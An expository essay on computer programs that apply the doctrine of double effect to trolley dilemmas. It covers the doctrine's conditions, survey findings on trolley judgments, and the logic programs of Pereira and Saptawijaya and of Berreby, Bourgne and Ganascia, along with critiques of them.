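# Computer simulations of the doctrine of double effect

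## The doctrine, the trolley cases and what a program must be given

The doctrine of double effect is the moral principle that a person may sometimes cause grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die, while a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralize the enemy. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the first raid can be permissible and the second cannot, even if both are certain to kill the same number of people.

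Since 2007 computer scientists have written programs that apply the doctrine to small invented dilemmas, mostly about a runaway trolley. Each program takes a description of a dilemma and returns a verdict on the acts open to the agent. The programmer has to define "means" and "intention" in a formal notation, without relying on a reader's judgment to interpret them.

### The four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with the principle, citing a passage on self-defence in the *Summa Theologica*. Augustine had condemned private killing in self-defence as a product of inordinate self-love. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, such as saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender may intend only the first. But a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully. Proportion in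 this passage means matching the force to the need, while later writers mostly use the word for weighing the harm against the benefit.

By the twentieth century Catholic moralists had turned the idea into a checklist. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 allows an act with a good and a bad effect only if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
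3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

An action usually meets both the second and third conditions or neither, since anyone who uses a harm to obtain a good intends the harm at least as a step on the way. An exception is a pilot who bombs a real military target and also wants the civilians beside it dead. He meets the third condition because their deaths do nothing for the military aim, but he fails the second because he intends them. This difference matters in practice to a programmer, because the third condition concerns how events cause one another and the second concerns the agent's state of mind.

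The fourth condition, proportionality, involves more than comparing how many people are harmed and saved. According to Peter Cataldo, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Catholic tradition considers how bad the bad effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. Under the New Catholic Encyclopedia's conditions, an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer went further in 1977, arguing that agents must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the foreseen harm small.

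The doctrine forbids some harms that the agent merely foresees and permits some that serve as a means. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain, but a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life. In its traditional Catholic form, the doctrine permits some harmful side effects but absolutely bans killing an innocent person for the sake of a good end. A secular version can allow killing as a means but require a stronger justification for it than for killing as a side effect. A programmer has to choose between these versions, because an absolute ban and a heavier weight against killing as a means require different code.

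### Six trolley cases

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, in an essay on abortion and the doctrine, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later devised variations on it. The first program to apply the doctrine, described by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, used six cases from the legal scholar John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007). Mikhail models moral knowledge on Noam Chomsky's account of grammar. On his view, people judge acts by rules they are not aware of, much as they judge sentences.

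All six cases start the same way. A trolley's conductor has fainted, and the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. The five die if the agent does nothing, but if he acts, they live and one man dies.

In Bystander, Hank stands beside a switch that will turn the trolley onto a parallel side track, where a man is standing with his back turned. The man contributes nothing to the rescue, because throwing the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty.

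In Footbridge, Ian stands next to a heavy man on a bridge over the track and can shove him into the trolley's path so that his body stops it. This case differs from Bystander in several ways at once: Ian uses the man's body to save the others, he has to touch the man, and he creates a new danger, whereas Hank only redirected an existing one.

Loop again involves no shove. Ned can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track that curves back to the main line. A heavy man stands on the side track, and hitting him will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. Without him, the trolley would return to the main line and kill them. Man-in-front has the same switch and side track, but the heavy thing there is an object, with a man standing in front of it. When Oscar throws the switch, the object slows the trolley, and the man dies because he is in the way.

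The remaining two cases again involve a footbridge. In Drop Man, Victor can throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, which is Footbridge without the physical contact. In Collapse Bridge, Walter can throw a switch that brings down the footbridge. The wreckage would stop the trolley, and a man who happens to be standing on the bridge would die.

Loop and Man-in-front differ almost only in whether the man or an object slows the trolley, as do Drop Man and Collapse Bridge. Both pairs test the doctrine more cleanly than Bystander and Footbridge, where someone who dislikes shoving people will give the same answers as someone who follows the doctrine.

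### What people answer

Mikhail, Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke ran the original experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1995 and 1999, according to Mikhail (2011) in *Six Trolley Problem Experiments*. One early comparison of Bystander with Footbridge had 40 participants. The difference between the two cases was statistically significant (chi-squared = 29.0, p < .001), according to Mikhail's (2017) lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*. The slides also include some of the participants' comments, such as "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

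Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used a much larger sample in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, analysing answers from some 5,000 people who visited their Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004. Each visitor read three dilemmas and one control story and said whether the act was morally permissible. The researchers dropped the 2.7 percent who, in the control, accepted a death that the agent could have avoided without any loss. They compared only each person's first answer, to prevent one story from affecting responses to the next.

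Denise is a passenger on the runaway train who can turn it onto a side track, and 89 percent of the people who read about her called the act permissible. The figure was 11 percent for the man who shoves another off the footbridge. Denise's case has the same causal structure as Bystander, although she is aboard the train and Hank is beside the track. The figures were 56 percent for Loop and 72 percent for Man-in-front. Both differences were statistically significant, but the first was much larger, with an effect size of 0.78 compared with 0.17 for the second.

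The pattern held in every subgroup large enough to test, by age, sex, religion and schooling. For the first pair, it also held by nationality and ethnicity. Although the visitors came from 120 countries, Americans gave more than four in five of the first answers to the Denise and footbridge stories, which limits how broadly the result applies.

A later, wider survey covered three of the six cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, gathered answers from 70,000 people through a website. In every country, participants were most willing to act in Bystander (which the paper calls Switch), less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. The survey asked what the man "should" do, rather than what he may do, and by the researchers' own estimate a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. Therefore, only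 the order of the cases can be compared between the two surveys, not the percentages.

| Case | What saves the five | Verdict listed by Pereira and Saptawijaya | "Permissible", Hauser and colleagues | Chose to act, country average, Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turning the trolley | Permissible | 89% (Denise) | 81% |
| Footbridge | The man's body | Impermissible | 11% | 51% |
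| Loop | The man's body | Impermissible | 56% | 72% |
| Man-in-front | The object behind the man | Permissible | 72% | – |
| Drop Man | The man's body | Impermissible | – | – |
| Collapse Bridge | The bridge | Permissible | – | – |

Pereira and Saptawijaya list Loop as "Impermissible" in a summary of human judgments that they attribute to Mikhail, and they count it in their program's favour that its verdicts match those of most people. In the web sample, however, a small majority of 56 percent judged it permissible for Ned to throw the switch (95 percent confidence interval, 53 to 59 percent). The figure was 49 percent among men and 61 percent among women. A program that forbids Ned to throw the switch therefore follows the doctrine but matches the judgment of only 44 percent of respondents. A single word per case hides this, because Footbridge, where nearly nine in ten object, gets the same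 label as Loop, where people divide almost evenly.

The 16-point gap between Loop and Man-in-front is still the best evidence here that ordinary judgment follows the doctrine, because the two stories differ in so little else, but it is evidence about groups. Among people who read both stories in one session, only 5.8 percent answered them differently, presumably because the near-identical wording made people answer them alike. Hauser and colleagues therefore sent the other story, 20 weeks later on average, to people who had seen only one and had answered it as the doctrine predicts. Of the 207 who replied, only a third also gave the answer the doctrine predicts for the second story.

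The researchers also asked people who had judged the two cases in a pair differently to justify themselves. The standard was lenient, since any true difference between the stories counted as a sufficient reason if the person based the judgment on it. For Denise and the footbridge, they coded 597 explanations and set aside 267 that were blank or brought in new assumptions, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the remaining 330, 70 percent did not give a sufficient reason. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others appealed to the numbers in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without resolving the conflict. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41 percent gave a sufficient reason, compared with 27 percent of the rest. For Loop and Man-in-front, only 23 explanations were usable, and three of them gave a sufficient reason.

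People seem unable to put this particular distinction, between a means and a side effect, into words. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared it with two other principles, that harm by action is worse than harm by omission and that harm with physical contact is worse than harm without. Participants generally cited action and contact when they defended their answers, but generally did not cite the difference between a means and a side effect, even though a quarter of them had some formal education in moral philosophy.

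Hauser and colleagues conclude that the principle may guide people's judgments without their being aware of it. A more cautious interpretation is that the answers fit the principle but might also fit some other unconscious rule. Either way, a programmer cannot get the rule by asking people for it, and must take it from the philosophers and use the survey answers only as a check.

### Loop and the doctrine of triple effect

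Philosophers also disagree about Loop. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili quotes Thomson's 1985 remark that some people feel more discomfort about turning the trolley in Loop than in Bystander. Michael Otsuka wrote in 2008 that turning it in Loop seems permissible to most moral philosophers. Anyone who thinks it is permissible but wants to forbid the shove in Footbridge needs a principle that distinguishes the two cases, since the man's body saves the five in both.

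Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order that a harm occur from acting because it will occur. Ned's first problem is a trolley heading for five people, and throwing the switch solves it. This creates a second problem, since the loop would bring the trolley back to them, but hitting the man on the loop would stop it. Ned would not throw the switch if the trolley were not going to hit the man, so he acts *because* it will hit him. On Kamm's account he need not be acting *in order to* hit him, so her doctrine can permit what he does. Whether this distinction describes a real difference in Ned's mind is disputed.

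In a variant of Loop, the loop is empty, and the agent turns the trolley onto it and then shoves a man onto the track solely so that the trolley will hit him. The doctrines of double and triple effect both forbid this, as they do in Footbridge, although the same number of people live and die as in Loop, and in much the same way. Pereira and Saptawijaya enable a program to tell the variant from Loop by representing whether the man was already on the track or the agent had to take a further step to put him there.

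### What the programmer has to supply

A person reading about Hank assumes many things without being told, such as that trolleys kill the people they hit, that a trolley on the side track is no longer on the main one, and that Hank throws the switch to save the five and has nothing against the man. A programmer has to give a machine all of this information explicitly.

A program must first be given a description of the situation, including where each person stands, which acts are open to the agent, and what follows from each. It also needs the moral status of each act, because the doctrine's first condition depends on it. Throwing a switch is morally neutral in itself, but shoving a man is arguably already wrong. In his diagrams, which sort what an agent does into end, means and side effects, Mikhail marks the shove as battery from the moment the agent throws the man. On that description,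 Footbridge fails the first condition, and the program need not check whether the harm is a means to the end.

The third condition requires a test of causation because it concerns whether the harm produces the good. The simplest candidate is the but-for test, which counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In Footbridge, Loop and Drop Man, the five would die without the collision with the man, so the collision is a cause of their rescue. It is not a cause in Bystander, Man-in-front or Collapse Bridge, where they would live anyway. The test therefore matches the listed verdicts in all six cases. But this result depends on applying the test to the collision rather than to the man's death. His death is not itself a cause of the rescue, because he would have stopped the trolley even if he had survived the impact. Philosophers call this difficulty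 the closeness problem.

Intention is harder because it cannot be determined from the physical events. The two bombers could drop the same bombs on the same street with different intentions. A programmer can either state the agent's goal and treat whatever the agent's plan uses to reach it as intended, or try to infer the goal from the agent's choices.

Finally, proportionality requires values that the machine can compare. Trolley programs can measure how bad the effect is by counting deaths, five against one. They can ignore certainty because the outcomes in the stories are certain by stipulation. Cataldo's list also includes the strength of the duty to prevent the bad effect, here the death of the one man, but counting deaths doesn't measure that strength.

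### Logic programs, stable models and the event calculus

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote all this as a logic program, a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Three lines are enough for a fragment of Bystander:

```
human(john).
on_side_track(john).
dies(X) <- human(X), on_side_track(X), switch_thrown.
```

The first two lines are facts. In the third, the arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and X stands for anyone. If the fact `switch_thrown` is added, the computer derives `dies(john)`; otherwise it derives no death.

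Rules can also contain the word "not", which has a special sense here:

```
trolley_goes_straight <- not switch_thrown.
five_die <- trolley_goes_straight.
```

The condition `not switch_thrown` holds whenever the program cannot show that somebody threw the switch, even if nothing proves that it stayed where it was. This is because logic programmers treat every statement as false unless the rules show it to be true. From these two lines alone the computer derives `five_die`, but if the programmer adds `switch_thrown`, it no longer does. The convention saves a lot of writing, since nobody has to list the things that are false. It is risky in ethics because if the programmer forgets to mention a second man on the side track, the program counts only one man there and ignores the harm to the other.

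Two rules of this kind can refer to each other:

```
switch_thrown <- not watching.
watching <- not switch_thrown.
```

Now there are two consistent ways to complete the story, one in which Hank throws the switch and one in which he watches. Logic programmers call each a stable model, after a definition that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave in 1988. A set of conclusions is stable if, when we assume it, the rules derive exactly that set. If we assume that `switch_thrown` is true and `watching` is false, the first rule derives `switch_thrown` and the second derives nothing, so this set is stable. The same reasoning holds with the two swapped. If we assume that both are true, neither rule applies, so neither conclusion is derived. If we assume that both are false, the rules derive both. Neither of these last two sets is stable.

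This suits moral dilemmas because each stable model can represent one decision together with its consequences. Pereira and Saptawijaya mark the possible decisions as abducibles, which are assumptions the system may try, and the system derives what follows from each. A rule with falsehood as its conclusion excludes any model that meets the rule's condition, so `falsum <- intentional_killing` removes every model in which an intentional killing takes place.

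Their rules contain no clock, and some later programs add one by means of the event calculus, a formal language that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world through fluents, conditions that can be true at one time and false at another, and through events that start or end them:

```
initially(alive(john)).
happens(hit(john), 2).
terminates(hit(john), alive(john)).
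```

Under a general law, a fluent that holds continues to hold until some event ends it. John is therefore alive at times 0, 1 and 2 and dead from time 3. The computer applies this law using the same convention as before, assuming that no event has ended John's life unless the program shows that one has.

A programmer cannot rely on the order of events to identify the means. The order does distinguish Footbridge, where the man is hit before the five are safe, from Bystander, where the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns, before it reaches the man. But in Man-in-front, the trolley strikes the man before it strikes the object behind him, so the harm comes before the rescue without helping to cause it. The New Catholic Encyclopedia's third condition allows for this, since it ranks the two effects "in the order of causality, though not necessarily in the order of time".

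## The first running program: Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007 to 2009

Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs label each killing as intentional (`i_kill`) or not intentional (`ni_kill`), and they forbid an act if its outcome is labelled `i_kill`. They have no test of causation, so their verdicts depend largely on how outcomes get their labels.

In a 2007 conference paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya published the rules for Bystander and Footbridge and reported results for all six cases. Their short companion paper from the same year, *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, allows any number of people on the side track in Bystander. The 2009 journal version adds the rules for the other four cases and a version of the doctrine of triple effect.

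### How ACORDA reaches a decision

All the programs run on ACORDA, which Lopes and Pereira introduced in *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA* as a system for programs that must choose among several possible futures. It was not made for ethics, and one of Pereira and Lopes's examples in *Prospective Logic Agents* is an agent choosing between tea and coffee.

The programmer lists the options by writing `expect(tea)` and `expect(coffee)`. A general rule then makes each of them available unless there is a reason against it:

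```
consider(A) <- expect(A), not expect_not(A).
```

If the programmer adds that high blood pressure is a reason against coffee and that the agent has high blood pressure, ACORDA immediately rules out coffee. It then derives what would follow if the agent took the remaining options. Each scenario becomes a stable model.

ACORDA then filters the models twice. It first applies the constraints, which are the `falsum` rules, to remove models that violate them. It then uses preference rules to compare the consequences of the remaining models and remove the worse ones. The order matters for the doctrine because a model removed by a constraint stays excluded, however many lives it would have saved.

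Pereira and Lopes let the comparison use numbers, such as the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. But they also think an agent with responsible tasks may need to follow some precepts regardless of the numbers, and their design has a place for a "moral theory", which the trolley papers supply. The doctrine of double effect fits this design well because the ban on killing as a means becomes a constraint and the weighing of harms becomes a preference.

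### Bystander, rule by rule

The description of Bystander starts with three facts: there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human. Hank's two options are `watching` and `throwing_switch`, and two further lines make them exclusive, so that no model contains both. If he watches, the trolley goes straight on and five people die:

```
train_straight <- consider(watching).
end(die(5)) <- train_straight.
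```

If he throws the switch, the trolley turns and kills John:

```
turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).
kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.
```

One more rule gives this branch its ending, and the label arises here:

```
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).
```

In words, if the trolley turns onto the side track and kills N people, the five live and the N killings are not intentional. None of the conditions to the right of the arrow concerns intention. The programmers judged from the story that John's death was a side effect and coded it as `ni_kill`.

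The two endings differ in form because, as Pereira and Saptawijaya explain, watching is an omission with only a bad consequence, while throwing the switch is an action with both a goal and a bad consequence. As a result, `die(5)` has no place for a label, and the program gives the same ending whether Hank watches because he wants the five dead or because he is too frightened to touch the switch.

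Two constraints now apply. One of them, `falsum <- not observed_end`, removes any model that lacks an ending, so that the system has to follow each option through to its consequences. The other is the ban on intentional killing, which takes two lines:

```
falsum <- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).
```

Neither model of Bystander contains `i_kill`, so both survive, and the choice falls to the preference rules. There are two of these. The first removes inaction when it costs more lives:

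```
elim([end(die(N))]) <- exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]), N > K.
```

Suppose N people die in one model, while in another they are saved but K people are killed unintentionally. One preference rule removes the first model if N is larger than K. Here N is 5 and K is 1, so the rule removes the model in which Hank watches and keeps the one in which he throws the switch. The other preference rule removes the model with the rescue if N is smaller than or equal to K, so Hank would watch if there were five people on each track.

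In the conference and journal versions, the death toll on the side track is always one because the rule contains `kill(1)`. The program would still count one death if a second man stood next to John. The companion paper corrects this by replacing John with a number, `human_on_side_track(1)`, which the program uses to count the killings. Changing the 1 to a 6 would make the program select watching.

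### Footbridge, with a man and with a rock

In Footbridge, John is human and heavy and stands near Ian, who can shove anything that stands near him. Three rules give the consequences:

```
on_track(X) <- consider(shove(X)).
kill(1) <- human(X), on_track(X).
stop_train(X) <- on_track(X), heavy(X).
```

Shoving John therefore puts him on the track, kills him and stops the trolley. The ending depends on what stopped it:

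```
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

Since John is human, the model in which Ian shoves him contains `i_kill(1)`, so the constraint removes that model. The only model left is the one in which Ian watches. There is nothing to compare it with, so the outcome would be the same even with five thousand people on the main track. The program therefore follows the absolute version of the ban.

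To test how flexible the rules are, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a heavy rock. In variant (a), the man and the rock are both within Ian's reach. Shoving the rock stops the trolley and kills nobody, so its ending is `ni_kill(0)`. The constraint eliminates shoving the man and the preference rule eliminates watching, so Ian shoves the rock. This shows that the program does not rule out shoving in general.

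In variant (b), either the man or the rock is near Ian, but not both, and the description does not specify which. Two rules that refer to each other, like the ones for Hank's choice in the earlier example of stable models, produce both possibilities. Three models satisfy the constraint: Ian watches with the man beside him, he watches with the rock beside him, or he shoves the rock. The sensible answer is for Ian to shove the rock if it is beside him and to watch if the man is there instead.

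The ordinary preference rule cannot give that answer. It compares every model with every other, so it would remove both models in which Ian watches, on the ground that shoving a rock kills fewer people. In one of those models there is no rock. Pereira and Saptawijaya put a special rule in its place:

```
elim([end(die(N)),stand_near(rock)]).
```

This removes any model in which people die while a rock is available. It gives the right result, but it no longer counts deaths, and it works only in stories that include a rock.

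### The results

The other cases mostly need new facts and new physical consequences. In Collapse Bridge, the facts describe the bridge itself as heavy and inanimate. In Man-in-front, the object is a rock and the man is called Jack. Loop has two variants with a rock, modelled on Footbridge, and a third for the doctrine of triple effect.

The full results from the journal version of 2009, put into words, are as follows.

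| Case | Models left after the constraint | Models left after the preference rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw switch; watch | Throw switch |
| Footbridge (a): man and rock both near | Watch; shove rock | Shove rock |
| Footbridge (b): either man or rock near | Watch, man near; watch, rock near; shove rock | Watch, man near; shove rock |
| Loop (a): man on left loop, rock on right loop | Switch to right loop; watch | Switch to right loop |
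| Loop (b): either man or rock on a single loop | Watch, man on loop; watch, rock on loop; throw switch, rock on loop | Watch, man on loop; throw switch, rock on loop |
| Loop (c): triple effect, loop either empty or with man on it | Watch, loop empty; watch, man on loop; throw switch, loop empty; throw switch, man on loop | Watch, loop empty; throw switch, man on loop |
| Man-in-front | Watch; throw switch | Throw switch |
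| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Watch; throw switch | Throw switch |

The original Footbridge and Loop cases have no separate rows, but the (b) variants cover them. When only the man is there, the agent watches. Every result agrees with the verdict that Pereira and Saptawijaya list for the case, except in Loop (c), where the principle is different.

Pereira and Saptawijaya count a decision as appropriate if it conforms with what most people decide in adhering to the doctrine, and they wrote each description knowing which decision that was. The agreement in the table therefore shows only that the rules work as intended. A case whose answer they had not settled in advance would be a harder test. The rock variants hardly qualify, since nobody doubts that Ian should shove a rock to save five people.

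The published rules for Loop (b) also contain a small slip. They give the ending as `end(save(5),i_kill(N))`, but the constraint checks for `end(save_men,i_kill(Y))`. As printed, the two do not match, and Ned would be free to send the trolley into the man. The table reports the opposite, so Pereira and Saptawijaya presumably ran a version with the same spelling in both places. Still, the ban depends entirely on a match between two labels, and no other part of the program would have caught the mistake.

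### Permitted and preferred

In Bystander, the program selects throwing the switch and discards watching. The doctrine permits Hank to throw the switch but does not oblige him to. A reader who takes the last column of the table as the doctrine's verdict will wrongly conclude that he must.

The middle column comes closer. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that the constraints leave only models with permissible actions, and in Bystander both of Hank's options remain. The program chooses between them using a separate principle, that among permissible acts one should choose the act with the fewest deaths. The principle is plausible, but a defender of the doctrine can reject it and hold that Hank is entitled to refuse to kill anyone. The same is true of Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge.

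But the middle column is not quite the doctrine's verdict either, because the program treats a disproportionately harmful act as less preferred, whereas the doctrine traditionally treats it as impermissible. Suppose there are six people on the side track in the companion paper's version of Bystander. All six killings carry the label `ni_kill`, so throwing the switch passes the constraint, and the middle column would list killing six people to save five among the permissible acts until the preference rule removed it in the next step.

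A simple repair would be to drop the preference rule that removes watching and keep the one that removes a rescue that kills at least as many people as it saves. Hank could then intervene or watch if one man were on the side track, but would have to watch if there were six. In Footbridge (a), however, Ian would be free to watch five people die even though he could save them with the rock beside him. The doctrine does not forbid this, since it concerns the harm that one may do in pursuit of a good end. To forbid it, the programmer would have to add a separate duty to rescue people when doing so requires little sacrifice.

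### The triple-effect version of Loop

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a further description, variant (c), for the doctrine of triple effect. It covers both Loop and the empty-loop variant described earlier. Ned can watch or throw the switch, and if the loop is empty, he can also give a shove after throwing the switch.

The endings have new labels. If the trolley hits a man who was already there, the ending is `standing_hitting`; if it hits a man whom Ned has put there, it is `placing_hitting`. If Ned watches, or sends the trolley round an empty loop and does nothing more, the five die. The ban now reads:

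```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).
```

The constraint therefore removes the model in which Ned shoves the man, but keeps the one in which he turns the trolley towards a man already standing there. In the final models, he throws the switch if the man is on the loop and watches if it is empty. Under the double-effect rules, in variants (a) and (b), he may not turn the trolley towards the man.

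Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the difference through a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which checks whether something is true in a model without assuming anything further. Pereira and Lopes illustrate it with an agent that considers scones only if it is already having tea, so wanting scones can never make it choose tea. In Loop, inspection finds an obstacle already on the track. On the empty loop it finds none, and there will be none unless Ned takes the extra step of shoving somebody. In *Computational Modelling of Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya claim that inspection can therefore draw Kamm's distinction. However, the published rules for Loop (c) never use inspection. The verdict comes from the constraint, which explicitly names `placing_hitting`.

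The idea that an extra step reveals an intention has a basis in Kamm's own argument, which Liao (2008) sets out in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. Suppose the trolley would jump over the man on the loop unless the agent gave it an extra push. Anyone who gave that push would clearly intend the trolley to hit him. But someone who turns the trolley in the ordinary Loop case need not be willing to give the extra push, and Kamm takes this as a sign that they do not intend the trolley to hit the man.

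Liao answers with his own case. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray. You notice that it contains nuts, to which he is fatally allergic. He doesn't know they are there, and you pass it. You did only what good manners required, and if he decided not to eat the nuts, you would not try to kill him in another way. Yet you surely intend his death. A program that took an extra step as the mark of intention would classify his death as unintended. So the absence of an extra step is poor evidence that a harm is unintended, even though its presence may be good evidence of intention.

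Liao also doubts that the doctrine covers Loop. Kamm's division of the case into two problems works only if Ned's aim is to keep the trolley from hitting the five from the front. But a trolley hitting them from behind would also kill them, so it is more natural to say that Ned wants to keep it from hitting them at all. On that description, hitting the man is part of how he does it. This cannot be settled from the program, because its only statement of Ned's aim is `save_men`, which appears in both endings.

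The programs also do not compare the two doctrines on the same description of a case. The double-effect constraint bans `i_kill`, the triple-effect constraint bans `placing_hitting`, and no published description produces both labels. The double-effect constraint would remove nothing in variant (c), so it would permit even the shove onto the empty loop. The triple-effect constraint would permit Ian's shove in Footbridge, although Pereira and Saptawijaya state that both doctrines forbid it. They obtained different verdicts on Loop by changing both the principle and the description of the case.

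The last step in variant (c) also has a gap. The published preference rules require `ni_kill` and a number, but the variant's endings do not count the man's death, so the rules do not apply. Some further rule, which the paper does not print, must have selected the two final models.

### Where the labels come from

In the best-known objection to these programs, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) argue in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* that Pereira and Saptawijaya write the moral verdict into the description of each case. The rules label each killing as intentional or not, so the program does not reason about what makes a killing intentional. Each new case needs a new program. The programmer also states the link between an act and its consequences, and the program has no account of causation from which to infer it. Berreby and colleagues add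 that the conditions of the `i_kill` rule (a human, a stopped train and a death) do not indicate an intentional killing, so they could just as well have led to the label for an unintentional one.

The objection is right about Bystander. One rule derives the label `ni_kill` from the facts that the trolley turned and that somebody died, and both would still be true if Hank had turned it in order to kill John. Replacing `ni_kill` with `i_kill` in that rule would reverse the verdict without conflicting with anything else in the program.

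The objection is less fair to the other five cases, at least in their double-effect versions. They all use nearly the same pair of rules, under which the killing is intentional if a human stops or slows the trolley and unintentional if an inanimate object does. Berreby and colleagues quote the rule for humans without the matching rule for objects, which makes the label look more arbitrary than it is. The variable X in `human(X), stop_train(X)` must stand for the same thing both times, so the condition holds only if a person stops the trolley. This is a crude test of whether the person serves as a means. To apply it, the program must first derive what stops the trolley. The test separates Loop from Man-in-front and Drop Man from Collapse Bridge, the two closely matched pairs.

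Bystander needs its own rule because nothing stops the trolley in that case. Turning the trolley is enough to save the five, so neither of the shared rules applies, and the programmer has to write the ending by hand. The same would be true of any rescue that does not involve putting something heavy in front of a trolley. The two bombers, for instance, would each need a handwritten label, and that label alone would determine the answer.

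Even within its range, the test covers only part of the doctrine. Berreby and colleagues match the constraint to the condition that the harm must not be the means, and the preference rules to proportionality. That leaves out the moral status of the act itself, so the program treats a shove as no worse than throwing a switch unless someone dies from it. It also leaves out the agent's state of mind. Despite its name, `intentional_killing` does not depend on what the agent wants, and if Hank throws the switch because he hates John, the program still applies the label `ni_kill`. The closeness problem does not arise either, because the rule for humans counts any case where a person is what stops the trolley and there is a death as an intentional killing.

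The test can also go wrong in one of the six cases. In Man-in-front, the facts place the rock on the side track with `on_side(rock)`, but they place Jack with `in_front_of(rock,jack)`. Jack is standing on the side track too, of course. Suppose that a programmer adds this fact, `on_side(jack)`, and also makes him heavy, as the story allows. The rule for slowing the trolley,

```
slowdown_train(X) <- turn_side, on_side(X), heavy(X).
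```

now applies to Jack as well as to the rock. The model gains the ending `i_kill(1)`, the constraint removes it, and Oscar may no longer throw the switch.

That verdict is wrong by the doctrine's own standard, because the rock would have saved the five without Jack. The but-for test would have given the right answer, but these rules cannot compute what would happen if Jack were not there. Pereira and Saptawijaya used counterfactual tests only in later programs. In the published version, Oscar may throw the switch because the programmers described Jack as in front of the rock and left out that he was on the track. The moral judgment in Man-in-front is therefore in the choice of facts, rather than in the labels, where Berreby and colleagues looked for it.

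## Deriving means from causes: Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015

Berreby and colleagues published their own program alongside their criticism of Pereira and Saptawijaya. The programmer describes where people stand and how trolleys move, and the program derives from this whether a harm serves as a means. Nothing in the program labels a killing as intentional, and it applies the same rules to both the switch and the shove.

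### A world without moral terms

The lower layer of the program uses the event calculus to describe a single world for both Bystander and Footbridge. The trolley starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4, one man is on section 3 of the side track, and another man is on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the man off the bridge onto the main track.

The rest happens through automatic events, which occur without the agent as soon as their preconditions hold. A trolley moves from one section to the next unless there are people on its section, in which case it crashes into them. A crash ends two fluents, the trolley's presence on that section and the victims being alive, so the trolley goes no further.

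Throwing the switch directly changes only the trolley's position. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, a later paper from the same group, describe two errors a program could make in connecting this act to a death. If it treated the man's death as a direct effect of throwing the switch, the act would be bad in itself, much like shooting him. If it instead compared the world before and after the act and attributed every change to the agent, it would do so even for the death of someone a hitman shot before the trolley turned. To avoid both errors, a program has to trace the steps between the act and the death.

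The upper layer contains the ethics and starts from a list of rights. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, desirable if it brings one about, and otherwise indifferent. In the trolley world, the relevant right is the right to be alive, so crashes are undesirable, while throwing the switch and pushing are both indifferent. Berreby and colleagues argue that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself, even though pushing someone off a bridge is wrong. Mikhail, by contrast, classifies the same push as battery.

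No event in the simulated world is desirable, since none brings anyone to life. The agent can do good only by preventing crashes, so the program must model prevention as well as causation.

### Suzy, Billy and the but-for test

Berreby and colleagues reject the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy threw a rock at a bottle and shattered it, and Billy, standing by with a second rock, would have thrown it if she had not. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test her throw did not cause the shattering, yet she is surely responsible for it.

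Their own definition looks only at what happened:

```
consequence(E,F) <- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
consequence(F,E) <- holds(F,T), precondition(F,E), occurs(E,T).
```

A fluent F is a consequence of an event E if E occurs, F is an effect of E, and F holds at the next moment. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is one of its preconditions and the event occurs while the fluent holds. A further rule joins these steps into chains. Suzy's throw therefore causes the shattering, and Billy's readiness to throw is not a cause. If Suzy doesn't throw and the description includes a rule that Billy then does, his throw causes the shattering.

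The original trolley stories have no one like Billy, so this problem does not arise in them. It would arise if a second bystander stood ready to throw the switch in case Hank did not. The but-for test would then imply that Hank's act was not a cause of John's death.

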